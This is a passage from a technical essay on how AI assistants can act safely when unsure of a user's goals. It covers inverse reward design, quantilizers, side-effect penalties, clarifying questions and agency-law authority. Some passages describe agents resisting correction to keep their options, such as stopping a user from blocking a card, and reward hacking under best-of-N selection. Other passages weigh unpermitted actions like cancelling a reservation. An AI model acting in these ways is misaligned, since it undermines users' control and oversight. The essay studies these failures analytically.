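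Normalising also makes the choice depend on which options are in the list. Suppose a room above a nightclub becomes available, worth −90 if Alice wants quiet and 0 if she wants to save money. The gap between best and worst under "quiet" grows from 20 to 100, so normalising makes the differences between the other options under that goal a fifth as large as before. The middling hotel then scores 0.89 and the quiet hotel 0.8, so adding a room that nobody would book changes which hotel the assistant books. The nightclub room would also affect the scores if the assistant equalised the variance of the utilities instead of their range.

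Theorists often limit the scale of rewards by assumption. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), for example, assumes that the true reward of every outcome lies between −1 and 1. This caps how much any goal can count, but the prior still determines how much of the range each goal uses, so one goal may use all of it and another only a small part.

A designer could also look for something that matters equally under both goals and measure everything else against it. Money would be a bad measure here, because Alice values it more if she wants to save it. An hour of her evening might be better, though choosing it still requires a judgment about her. The assistant can always work out how much its choice depends on the scale. Here it should book the quiet hotel unless it thinks that Alice would have over 1.7 times as much at stake if she wanted to save money as she would with the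 other goal.

### Inverse reward design

AI researchers have mostly started instead with a goal that a designer has written down. They assume that it is wrong in places and look for ways to act on it without doing much damage.

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward function as evidence. A designer writes it with certain situations in mind and checks that it produces good behaviour there. She is therefore more likely to write a given function if it would have led to good behaviour in those situations by the standard of what she really wants. In symbols, with *w* for the true goal and *w̃* for the one she wrote,

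P(*w̃* given *w*) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour that *w̃* produces in training).

The number β measures how good the designer is at writing reward functions. The robot inverts the rule to get a posterior over true goals. Any two goals that would have led to equally good behaviour in training remain equally credible, apart from any difference in the prior.

The test world, Lavaland, is a grid of dirt, grass and target squares. The designer wants the robot to reach the target quickly and stay off the grass, and she forgets that lava exists. Her training map contains none, so her reward function is no evidence of how she values lava. Suppose a shortcut across lava saves 1 point of travel, and the robot thinks lava is equally likely to be worth −20, 0 or 20. The average is 0, so a robot that maximizes expected utility takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the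 robot sample possible goals from its posterior and choose the route whose lowest score across those goals is highest, which takes it around the lava.

Lava covered 5 percent of the squares in the test maps, and the experiment measured how often the robot stepped on it. In the simple versions, where the robot could tell lava from other terrain, it reliably avoided the lava, while a robot that took the reward function literally often stepped on it. In harder versions, the robot saw each square only as fifty numbers, with no category for lava. It still did better than the literal robot. But it stepped on lava much more often when a classifier had first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, since the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

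A robot that avoids whatever it cannot evaluate also misses good things, such as the giant pot of gold in the paper's example. The paper's proposed remedy is to ask the designer. The worst-case rule also depends on an arbitrary choice of zero, a problem discussed in the paper's appendix. If one of two actions is set to zero, the robot takes that action unless the other is better under every goal it considers. Setting the starting square to zero makes the robot stay where it is when it is very unsure. Of the reference points the researchers tried, the average of the training behaviour worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. They expect the right choice to vary from case to case.

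A more recent method applies similar pessimism to language models. Developers often train these models to maximise a learned score of response quality. Because the score is unreliable for unusual responses, they add a penalty for drifting far from the original model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead retrains the score so that it does not overrate unusual responses. In the paper's experiments, a model could then maximise the score without the penalty and without exploiting errors in the score. The paper argues that this lets training reach good responses that the penalty would have excluded, so pessimism about the score can sometimes make a system less restricted overall.

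### Quantilizers

An agent can also be careful by not always choosing the action that scores highest. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the *quantilizer* of Jessica Taylor, who worked at the institute. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the top few percent.

The assistant in the earlier example valued 999 hotels correctly but gave a value of 12 to a building site worth −50. Suppose the real hotels' values are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and a careless human booker would choose each of the thousand places equally often.

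| How the assistant chooses | Chance of booking the building site | True expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Like the human booker | 0.1% | 4.9 |
| At random from the top 50% | 0.2% | 7.4 |
| At random from the top 10% | 1% | 8.9 |
| At random from the top 1% | 10% | 4.0 |
| Highest score | 100% | −50 |

Picking at random from the top 10 percent makes any action at most ten times as likely as in the original distribution. The expected harm can therefore be at most ten times what the human booker would cause, however wrong the assistant's scores are. Taylor proved this bound for any fraction, and proved that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better.

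But the assistant cannot draw up this table, because it doesn't know about the building site. *Embedded Agency* (2019) objects that continuing to adjust the chosen fraction seems to improve performance until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. Nobody has said where to get a trustworthy distribution of actions. A quantilizer also has no special reason to make the agents it builds quantilizers, though MIRI points out that it will rarely hand its work to a maximizer if doing so is very unlikely under the original distribution.

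Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games, partly because the bound multiplies across steps. Suppose some harm requires three steps in a row, and a person takes each one time in a hundred. A person then causes the harm once in a million attempts, but an assistant that picks from the top 10 percent at each step could cause it once in a thousand.

The idea has reappeared in work on language models, mostly without the name. In *best-of-N*, a model produces *N* answers, and a program returns the one with the highest score. An answer can be returned only if it is among the *N*, so best-of-*N* makes it at most *N* times as likely as it was under the model alone. A quantilizer that chooses from the top 1/*N* has the same bound. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, there is at least one threshold at which selecting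 harder for the score begins to lower the true reward. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) derives a rule that differs from a quantilizer only in how it sets its cutoff. The rule draws from the original model's answers and keeps only those whose estimated reward reaches the cutoff.

The agent can also choose among the *N* candidates at random, favouring high scores to an adjustable degree. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. It ran 60 cases ten times each, choosing from 75 candidate actions at a time. No setting was best on both measures for every type of scoring error, and the paper calls the method "a modest mitigation".

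### Keeping options open

An assistant can also avoid damage by avoiding actions that would be hard to correct. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of spilling paint in a factory, which interferes with many different goals that require a clean floor. His method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of extra goals, which may be random, and penalises it for changing how well it could achieve them:

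score = value for the stated task − λ × average change in what the agent could achieve for the extra goals.

The agent measures the change against what it could have achieved by doing nothing at that step. Suppose a quiet hotel that charges at booking is worth 10 for the stated task but reduces what the assistant could still do for three other goals by 6, 5 and 4, an average of 5. A chain hotel with free cancellation is worth 7 and doesn't reduce any of them. With λ at 1, the quiet hotel scores 5 and the chain hotel 7, so the assistant books the chain hotel. If λ is below 0.6, it books the quiet one. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ with one that the system adjusts as it runs, and gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

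Researchers first justified such penalties by intuition. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, derived something similar from an assistance game in which the human reveals the true goal later and the agent learns nothing about it until then. They prove that the best policy trades off the average reward before the revelation against the ability to serve a range of goals after it. If the human has a fixed chance *p* of revealing the goal at each step, the agent can treat the value of each state as

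(1 − *p*) × average reward there + *p* × average of the best it could achieve from there under each goal,

and discount the future somewhat more steeply than before.

In the hotel example, suppose the assistant can either make a final booking at the quiet hotel, worth 6 on average, or hold a middling room, worth 4, that it can cancel. If it holds the middling room and Alice reveals her goal in time, it will switch to a hotel worth 10 to her. If the chance that she does is *r*, holding the room is worth 4(1 − *r*) + 10*r* on average, which is more than 6 when *r* is above one third.

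If Alice will never say anything more, the assistant again maximises the average reward and has no reason to pay extra for a room it can cancel. While she is on the plane, it does have a reason, because she will land before check-in and can then tell it whether to keep the room.

Turner and colleagues tested the 2020 version of the penalty in two small grid worlds, revealing the true goal after ten steps. In one, an agent on its way to a goal square could push a crate irreversibly into a corner. The penalised agent did better than an ordinary one on 78 percent of 1,000 random goals. In the other, a person paced across the agent's path, and the penalised agent did better on only 49 percent. The researchers don't know why the results differ. When the true goal was to reach the square without the side effect, the penalised agent did far better in both worlds. It lost very little when the true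 goal was the exact opposite. The researchers have not shown that this penalty solves their game.

The comparison with doing nothing is hard to define. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination and Theory of Mind* (2025) explains that an agent that compares the world with its starting state may incur penalties for changes it did not cause, such as a hotel raising its prices overnight. If it instead compares the world with one in which it had never acted, it may have a reason to undo its own good work. An assistant that stopped an airline from wrongly cancelling Alice's flight could then reduce its penalty by cancelling the flight itself.

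The paper follows earlier work in comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment, so doing nothing never incurs a penalty. But if the assistant has already cancelled the guesthouse, doing nothing leaves Alice without a bed. Turner and colleagues call the choice of baseline "more of an art than a science". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Kosoy's proposal for a different baseline, the result an agent would get by always leaving the decision to the human. This is a better standard than inaction for judging an assistant, because Alice would have acted if the decision had been left to her.

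*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that these penalties also protect the agent's own options rather than those of the people it affects. An assistant that can use Alice's credit card can serve many goals, so it has a reason to keep her from blocking the card. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that preserves its own abilities may prevent people from correcting it. The Mother-Child paper first rules out actions that would cause unacceptable harm to others, then lets the agent pursue its objective among the remaining actions. Some earlier work instead gave priority to the task and reduced side effects only within an allowed loss of performance.

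Little of this has reached the language models that now book and buy things. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly tested such agents for side effects afterwards instead of training them to avoid them. The paper cites Li (2026), who found that when an agent's first request was still pending or had arrived twice, frontier agents repeated an action that changes outside records in 56 to 74 percent of cases. Alice could end up paying for the same room twice.

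### Whose caution?

The methods above build in some degree of caution, and Alice may be more or less cautious than her assistant's designer. The philosopher Johanna Thoma discusses this problem for human decision-makers in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022). A patient has a life-threatening condition, and she values each remaining year equally. One treatment will certainly take 2 years off her life. The other has a 10 percent chance of taking 18 years and otherwise takes none.

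The gamble has the smaller expected loss, 1.8 years, so a risk-neutral patient takes it. A patient who dreads losing 18 years may prefer to lose 2 for certain, and many decision theorists now regard both choices as rational. The simple risk-weighted rule used earlier squares the probability of each improvement on the worst outcome. It gives the gamble a score of −18 + 0.9² × 18 ≈ −3.4, which is worse than the −2 for the certain loss. It also gives the quiet hotel −10 + 0.8² × 20 = 2.8, so a risk-averse assistant books the middling hotel, which scores 4.

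Thoma distinguishes three answers for someone who has to choose on the patient's behalf and knows her attitude to risk:

- any reasonable attitude will do, including the chooser's own;
- morality requires one particular attitude, such as neutrality or caution;
- the chooser should adopt the patient's attitude.

Lara Buchak finds it intuitive that we should defer to the patient's attitude to risk. If nobody knows that attitude, she would have the chooser adopt the most cautious one that is still reasonable. She argues that nobody could reasonably blame a chooser for being too careful within those limits, but someone could blame a chooser for being too daring. Thoma replies that Buchak's original paper does not justify this asymmetry. Hecht argues that a risk may be permissible when it gives a person in a bad situation her only chance of a minimally decent life.

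Luc Bovens agrees about caution when the patient's attitude is unknown, but he rejects the duty to defer. He thinks a chooser may reasonably be more careful for others than for herself, because she may not want a disaster to happen while she is responsible. Thoma objects that if the attitude is the chooser's to decide, it is unclear why she may depart from the patient's attitude only by being more cautious.

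People's actual behavior offers little guidance. In a meta-analysis, Polman and Wu (2020) found that the choices people made for others had little to do with their predictions of what those others would choose. In some settings people were more cautious for others than for themselves, and in other settings less. People regularly don't defer, but that doesn't show they have no duty to.

Thoma thinks that how much respect a person's attitude to risk deserves depends largely on what such an attitude is. Suppose you would have accepted a certain loss of some years of life, but your doctor gambles for you and you lose none. If you also cared about not being exposed to the risk, the doctor deprived you of something, and the usual reasons for respecting a person's values apply. If your caution was only a way of pursuing a long life, you got everything you wanted, and the caution might deserve no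 more respect than a habit of always taking the left of two identical lettuces. It might also be part of your character, but even then a cautious person may be happy for her representative to be bolder.

Unlike the patient, who doesn't know how the treatment will turn out, Alice knows whether she wants quiet. She would never face her assistant's gamble, so her behavior in casinos or hospitals may not show how much risk she would want someone to take when guessing what she wants. She might be relaxed about risks she understands but furious when somebody guesses wrong about her.

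### The user or the designer?

A machine's designer makes the same choice for thousands of users at once. This raises a further question, which does not arise for a human assistant, about whether the machine stands in for its user or for the designers and regulators who control many machines. Thoma calls this the *moral proxy problem* in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*.

In one of her examples, a rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has an even chance of saving three. The gamble saves 1.5 people on average, but a human coordinator could reasonably choose the certain rescue. Suppose instead that a designer must set one policy for a hundred independent cases like this. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always gambling saves 150 on average, with less than a half-percent chance of saving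 fewer than 100.

The same thing happens with driverless cars. A car can stay in its lane, with a 0.3 percent chance of killing one person, or change lanes, with a 0.1 percent chance of killing two. A driver might stay in lane to rule out killing two people. Over 100,000 such cases, staying in lane kills about 300 people and changing lanes about 200. Thoma concludes that a machine standing in for its user may need to be risk-averse, while one standing in for its designer should be risk-neutral.

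She sees drawbacks to both policies. Acting on each user's caution almost certainly leads to worse results overall. Acting on the designer's preferences takes away users' choices on matters where reasonable people differ, and it seems unfair to hold users responsible for decisions that make sense only in the aggregate. Dividing responsibility between users and designers does not settle which policy to program.

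Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* proposes two ways of thinking about AI agents, as proxies for their users or as off-the-shelf tools. It adds that reckless agents can expose developers to legal and moral liability, so developers have their own interest in how agents handle risk. It also compares ways of adapting an agent to a user's attitude to risk, and argues that some methods of learning that attitude are much more reliable than others.

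The argument for risk neutrality depends on the choices being independent, and doubt about goals often isn't independent from one user to the next. If 100,000 users each have an independent 80 percent chance of wanting quiet, booking quiet hotels for all of them is worth close to 600,000 in total, compared with 400,000 for middling hotels. But suppose the 80 percent figure is an average from two human models that the designer finds equally credible. If the first model is right, 99 percent of these users want quiet, and the quiet hotels are worth about 980,000 in total. If the second is right, only 61 percent do, and the total is about 220,000. Serving more users does not reduce this risk, because every copy of the assistant relies on the same human model. A designer who is cautious about this risk is therefore not making the mistake that Thoma describes.

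## When should the agent ask before it acts?

While Alice is on a plane, her assistant has to act on what it already believes. On most days it could message her first, so it has to decide whether a question is worth sending. It should ask if the expected improvement from the answer outweighs the burden on the principal, using the same averages as for the booking itself. For Alice, the burden includes reading the question, thinking about it and replying. It may also include a worse booking, because the best room can go while the assistant waits.

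### What an answer is worth

In the three-hotel example, the quiet hotel and the cheap one are each worth 10 or −10, depending on Alice's goal, and the middling one is worth 4. If Alice says which goal she has, the assistant books the right hotel and gets 10. If it doesn't ask, it gets the expected utility of the best booking given its current beliefs. Her answer is worth the difference between 10 and that expected utility.

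| Belief that Alice wants quiet | Best booking without asking | Expected utility | Worth of a full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Middling | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | Quiet | 6 | 4 |
| 0.95 | Quiet | 9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | Quiet | 9.8 | 0.2 |

If a message bothers Alice by 1, the assistant should ask when its belief is between 0.05 and 0.95. If she is in a meeting and a message bothers her by 5, it should ask only when its belief is between 0.25 and 0.75.

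Many answers are less informative than this. Suppose the assistant starts at 0.5 and asks how Alice liked her last hotel, and her reply will favour one goal over the other by two to one. As before, evidence that weak would not change the booking, so the question is worth nothing. If her reply favoured one goal by four to one, the assistant would make a booking worth 6 instead of 4, so the question would be worth 2.

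A question can remove a lot of doubt and still be worthless. If Alice is equally likely to want any of eight breakfasts, asking which one she wants yields three bits of information, while asking "quiet or cheap?" yields at most one. An assistant that picks the question that most reduces its doubt will therefore ask about breakfast, even if every hotel serves all eight and the answer cannot change the booking.

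Valuing questions one at a time can also lead an assistant to skip useful ones. The question about Alice's last hotel was worth nothing by itself, but two independent questions of that strength are together worth about 1.1, because the replies will agree five times in nine and move the belief to 0.8 or 0.2. An assistant that looks only one question ahead never asks the first, even if each would bother Alice by only 0.1.

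Sometimes the agent doesn't need to ask because the context makes an ambiguous request clear. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, a player asks for "the red key" when several keys are red. The assistant works out which one she needs from where she is heading, and fetches it.

As with deference, the assistant estimates the probabilities itself. If it misreads Alice's politeness and is 99 percent sure that she doesn't mind noise, it values her answer at 0.2 and doesn't ask, even though her answer would have prevented a loss of 20.

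### Acting first and being corrected

A booking that Alice can correct is itself a kind of question. Suppose the rooms are refundable, and putting a wrong booking right costs her *k* in total. At a belief of 0.8, the assistant can book the quiet hotel and wait for complaints, which is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (10 − *k*) = 10 − 0.2*k*.

If a question lowers the value of the outcome by *c*, asking first is worth 10 − *c*. So acting first is better if a correction lowers the value by less than five times as much as a question does. At a belief of 0.5, acting first is better only if a correction lowers it by less than twice as much. The assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues trained in Minecraft acted first. It built, and players who disliked the result broke a block.

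All this assumes that Alice notices the mistake. Let *k* be 2. If she catches every wrong booking, acting first loses 0.4 on average. If she catches only half of them in time, and each of the others leaves her 20 worse off, the average loss rises to 0.2 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 20) = 2.2. Asking is then better if a question leaves her only 1 worse off.

Acts that nobody can undo may deserve a question even when the assistant is nearly certain. Suppose it is 99 percent sure that Alice wants it to tell the conference she is withdrawing, and a mistaken withdrawal would leave her 500 worse off. The chance to avoid that mistake is worth 5, which is more than asking costs on most days. (Whether the assistant may write to the conference at all is a matter of authority, and no expected utility settles it.)

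### REVOIR

A chat language model usually makes no such calculation. It asks or answers according to habits from its training. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the usual training discourages questions, because raters judge one reply at a time and an answer looks better than a question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, from September 2026, describes a program called REVOIR that does make the calculation. REVOIR needs no further training because it gets each part of the calculation by prompting an ordinary language model.

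One query in the tests was "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" Edmund Gwenn played him in the 1947 film and Richard Attenborough in the 1994 remake. REVOIR handles such a query as follows.

1. The language model lists five things the user might mean. It scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and the program rescales the scores into probabilities.
2. The model writes the answer it would give now and scores it under each possible meaning. The weighted average, minus the cost to the user of reading the answer, is the value of acting.
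3. The model drafts five questions. For each question and each possible meaning, it simulates the user's reply, revises the probabilities, writes the answer it would then give, and scores that answer. The weighted average, minus the cost of the messages, is the value of asking.
4. If the best question has a higher value than acting, the program sends it and starts again when the user replies. Otherwise it answers.

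Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to the 1947 film and 0.3 to the remake. "Edmund Gwenn" scores 1 under one meaning and 0 under the other, so giving that answer has an expected score of 0.7. Asking "which version?" leads to a perfect answer either way, so it scores 1 minus a penalty for asking. But an answer that names both actors, like the middling hotel, might score 0.9 under either meaning, and then a question can add at most 0.1.

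If the user can correct a wrong answer, the program adds the expected benefit of a correction to the value of acting. It estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the probability of the most likely meaning, which here is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. Answering "Edmund Gwenn" is then worth 0.7 + 0.3 × 1 = 1, minus 0.3 times the penalty for needing a correction, so it is better to answer first unless that penalty is large.

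REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it would miss the pair of weak questions about Alice's hotels. It can also undervalue a question when its list of possible meanings leaves out the user's real one, because no simulated reply will mention that meaning. A real reply may still lead the model to add it, since the model revises the list after every message.

### Ambiguous queries

The researchers tested REVOIR on CondAmbigQA, a set of ambiguous queries. One language model simulated a user who knew what she meant, and the same model graded the final answers from 0 to 1. Messages up to a set length carried no penalty. Beyond that length the penalty rose, and at twice the length it equaled the score for a perfect answer.

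The differences between methods were small. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, answering immediately scored 0.49. A model that was shown the right answer and restated it in its own words scored only 0.62, so asking questions could improve the score only a little. REVOIR scored 0.54 with about two questions per query and 0.55 with between five and six. A variant that aimed to reduce its uncertainty rather than improve its answer asked up to nine questions but never scored above 0.54. One rival method scored higher than REVOIR, at 0.56. It ran an ordinary reasoning prompt twenty times and decided whether to ask by a vote across the runs, which took more than three times as much computation as REVOIR's most compute-intensive setting.

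REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct it. With the most generous word limit, it went from 5.6 questions per query to 2.6, and received 1.3 corrections. With the tightest limit, it went from about two questions to one, but questions and corrections together slightly exceeded the original number of questions. The variant that aimed only to reduce doubt asked about as many questions whether or not users could correct it.

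Ordinary reasoning models asked less when they were set to think harder. At any setting above "low", GPT-5.4-mini hardly ever asked for clarification, and its answers improved little and unevenly. The researchers found similar trends in Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. They suspect that the models use the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to check whether they have understood the request. They infer this from the models' behaviour, but the pattern itself suggests that more thinking may not be enough to make an agent notice its doubt.

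When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite answered at once with more than minimal reasoning, it beat every method that asked questions. It did so by listing the actors from several versions of the film, and the grading did not penalise length. Whether that is good service depends on how much the user minds reading a longer answer, which again somebody has to estimate.

### Household tasks

The second test, called ADAPT, gave the assistant a cooking task, such as preparing an omelette, for a simulated person with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The score was the share of these preferences that the result satisfied. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other assistants could also ask along the way. The results for people whose preferences had not appeared in training or in examples were:

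| Assistant | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| Ordinary reasoning prompt | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| Trained to ask | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| Always asks | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR without examples | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR with examples of other people | 56.0% | 2.0 |
| Told the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of preferences, compared with 43 to 44 percent for the assistant trained to ask, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. For people whose preferences were among the examples, REVOIR satisfied 58.8 percent and the trained assistant 44.1 percent.

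The rule for asking accounts for only part of the gain, and it helps little when the assistant has a poor set of possible goals to work with. The figures in the table come from a version of REVOIR that keeps a separate probability for each preference. Another version used the same rule but compared complete sets of preferences. Without examples, it satisfied only 33 to 36 percent of preferences, about the same as the ordinary reasoning prompt, which asked about as often. Much of the improvement therefore came from a better way of representing doubt, and some from examples that gave the assistant a better prior.

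Simulated users let experimenters measure whether a question helped, because the experimenters know what each user wanted. But simulated users may also be easier to question than people. The ambiguous-query test included two checks on this. In the first, the simulated user brushed off one question in five with replies like "just go with your best guess", and REVOIR still gave the best answers when it could not be corrected. In the second, nine people from the researchers' university read logged conversations and judged, in the user's place, whether the last answer was good enough. Their verdicts matched the simulated user's in 72 of 89 conversations, but they agreed with only 8 of its 18 rejections. Real users might therefore accept more answers and send fewer corrections than simulated ones. Because the nine people only read conversations, the check also didn't measure how long they would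 put up with being questioned themselves.

### Learning from a mentor when some mistakes are permanent

An agent can also ask whenever its situation is unfamiliar, without estimating how useful the answer would be. A Berkeley group that includes Russell has studied how well this can protect an agent that starts with no knowledge and cannot undo its worst mistakes.

An agent may face two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. It can't safely find out which is which by trying them. Most guarantees in learning theory rest on the assumption that an agent can recover from any error, so it can safely try everything. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, instead let the agent ask a *mentor*, who shows it what he would do.

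They assume that the agent can transfer what it learns between similar situations, which they call *local generalization*. If the mentor took some action in one situation, taking it in another adds a risk of at most *L* times the distance between the two situations, where *L* is a fixed number. For example, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray usually call for the same treatment.

Even so, an agent that asks more and more rarely can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. Suppose the range of possible situations is one unit long and is split into 10,000 equal sections, each with one safe action chosen by a coin toss. The wrong action is harmless at the edge of a section and slightly risky in the middle. If *L* is 1, its average risk of catastrophe is 1 in 40,000. If the agent makes a million decisions and asks a thousand questions, at least 9,000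 sections never get a question. The agent therefore guesses in about 900,000 decisions and chooses wrongly in about 450,000 of them. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

The agent can do much better if the mentor's way of deciding comes from a known family of rules that is simple enough to learn from examples. Plaut and colleagues give the agent a standard learning program that keeps mistakes rare by predicting what the mentor would do. Before following a prediction, the agent looks for a similar situation in which the mentor took the same action, and asks if it finds none. This check keeps each mistake small. The agent also asks at random from time to time so that the learning program keeps improving.

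With this method, the agent's total added risk of catastrophe falls towards zero as the planned number of decisions grows, and so does the share of decisions on which it asks. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee from avoiding disaster to earning reward in a world that the agent's own actions change. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and acts independently. This is stricter than the standard in some earlier work, which measured only whether the agent did as well as possible from wherever it had ended up. An agent that had ruined everything would meet that earlier standard, because nothing it did afterwards could matter. Under the stricter comparison, the agent's average shortfall still goes to zero, and so does its rate of asking.

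Both go to zero slowly. If it takes *n* numbers to describe a situation and the agent makes *T* decisions, the guaranteed share of decisions on which it asks shrinks in proportion to

*T*^(−1/(2*n* + 2)).

Ignoring constant factors, an agent that makes a million decisions asks on about 3 percent of them if *n* is 1, and on about 53 percent if *n* is 10. With *n* at 10, it would have to make 10²² decisions to get down to 10 percent. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Their agent learns only by asking, so they expect that starting with recorded examples could help a good deal.

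Other assumptions would be hard to meet in Alice's case. The agent must observe its whole situation and measure exactly how far it is from earlier ones. If the assistant's description of a room omits whether it is refundable, the assistant can't distinguish a nonrefundable room from ones Alice has approved, and books it without asking. The mentor must also always be available. The guarantee is relative to the mentor's performance, so an assistant that learns from a careless Alice becomes about as careless as she is. However, the agent needs no prior over goals and no estimate of what a question is worth. It asks its random questions even when it is sure of itself, which an agent following a rule based on its own estimates would never do.

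### How often a coding agent stops to ask

Evidence from real use comes mainly from Claude Code, a program that writes and runs software for its users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with models accessed through the company's programming interface. It counted clarifying questions across 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, according to figure captions reprinted by MarketNews. As goals got more complex, Claude Code stopped to ask and users interrupted it more often, but its own stops increased faster. On the most complex goals, it asked for clarification in 16.4 percent of turns and users interrupted in 7.1 percent, according to the software company Cosmic's account of the study.

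Cosmic takes this as a sign that the program recognises its own uncertainty. The numbers are consistent with that reading, but also with a program that has learned to ask more on long tasks regardless of how uncertain it is. The program also stops for several different reasons. According to Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, the most common was to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent), followed by gathering diagnostic information (21 percent). Only 13 percent of stops were to clarify a vague request.

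A record of sessions also doesn't show whether a question was worth asking. It records a question that saved a day's work the same way as one that wasted a minute, and it omits questions the program should have asked but didn't. The REVOIR experiments can score each method because someone fixed the right answer in advance. For real users, the best substitute would be a trial in which a program asked in a random half of borderline cases and acted without asking in the rest, so researchers could compare the results and the time people spent.

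The way people use Claude Code suggests that many prefer correcting the agent to answering its questions. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 percent, according to a summary by CFA UK, a professional body for investment managers. Experienced users also interrupt more often. This makes sense if corrections take little effort, and Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that most of the actions in the study were low-risk and reversible. Only a tiny fraction were irreversible, such as sending messages to people outside. Asking first is most useful before these few actions, and we can learn almost nothing about them from an average over all turns.

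The reasons for interrupting are harder to interpret. In Darwin AI's account, users supplied missing technical context in 32 percent of interruptions. Some of those users were probably telling the program things it should have asked about. Others may have found it quicker to let the program start and add a detail when it went wrong than to answer questions first.

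## How should the agent treat limits and conflicts that nobody spelled out?

An agent can judge each question by how much the answer would help and still never ask whether it is allowed to act. Alice's assistant still has to determine whether it may act on the guesthouse reservation she made weeks ago.

### Permission and preference

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 90 percent chance that Alice has forgotten the guesthouse and a 10 percent chance that she has promised the room to a friend. Cancelling would be worth 90 to her in the first case, because it would save her money, and would leave her 200 worse off in the second. The expected value of cancelling is therefore 0.9 × 90 − 0.1 × 200 = 61.

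A designer could treat permission as one more preference and subtract a penalty whenever the assistant does something Alice has not permitted. With a penalty of 50, the cancellation is still worth 11, so the assistant goes ahead. A penalty of 100 stops this cancellation but not one that would save her twice as much. A large enough benefit outweighs any fixed penalty, just as a long enough list of tasks outweighs a fixed bonus for accepting dismissal.

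The alternative is to use permission to determine which options are open, and expected utility only to choose among those. The 61 then doesn't matter, because cancelling isn't one of the options. The drawback is that nine times in ten, Alice pays for a room she has forgotten. But the room is hers to keep or give up, and the 90 percent is only the assistant's estimate. If its human model is wrong, the same mistake can lead it to overestimate the benefit and underestimate the chance that she would object. A limit based on what Alice has said and done doesn't change whenever the assistant revises its view of what she would like. She can also rely on that limit, for example by promising the room to a friend without telling the assistant.

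The assistant still has to infer where the limits lie, too. Courts have long made this inference about human agents.

### Actual authority

The standard summary of American agency law is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006). Judges and legislators rely on it heavily, though it isn't a statute. Under its definition, an agent has *actual authority* for an act if, when acting, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants the agent to do it, and that belief accords with the principal's "manifestations", meaning what she has conveyed by words or conduct.

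This again makes permission depend on a guess about Alice's wishes, but the guess is restricted. It has to be about what she wants the assistant to do, which is narrower than what would please her. It has to be based on something she has conveyed. It also has to be reasonable, so the assistant's own certainty is not enough.

Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, explains that such authority covers what the principal expressly directs and whatever is "necessary or incidental" to her objectives. Someone who has to drive a parcel across the country may buy petrol on the principal's account. In another example, Paul hires Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books. Adam may sign a purchase agreement for them, but the seller, who bullied Paul at school, has slipped in a clause sending any claim about the bullying to arbitration. Adam has no authority to accept that clause, because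 no reasonable person would think an instruction to buy books covers giving up a trial about something else. In a real 2018 case, a court held that a tax and estate planning lawyer had no authority to sign an arbitration agreement that came with a hospital admission form.

An agent can bind the principal to extra terms that come with the job. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) describes a case in which roofers ordered and opened shingles with contract terms printed on the package. The court held the homeowners to those terms because a person who hires roofers expects them to buy and open shingles.

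An agent's discretion also depends on how much the principal has said. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) imagine a boss who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day, then gets on the phone. The assistant chooses a courier that charges $150, although another charges $100 and the post office charges $75. Desai and Riedl think this was probably within the assistant's authority, given the urgency and the lack of direction. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) point out that if the boss had set a $100 limit, the assistant might have to pay the other $50 himself.

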